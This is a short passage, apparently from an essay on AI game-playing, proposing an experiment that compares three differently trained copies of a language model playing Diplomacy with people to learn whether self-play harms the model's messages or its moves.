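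Such a test would be easier now that general language models can complete a game of Diplomacy from a prompt. Researchers could train one copy of a model by self-play on both moves and messages, without any human Diplomacy games. They could train a second copy the same way, but use human games to keep it close to how people play. A third copy could use self-play only for moves and keep the original model's way of writing. All three would then play with people. If the third copy did better than the first, self-play had probably damaged the first copy's messages. If those two did equally badly, the problem would more likely be the moves.
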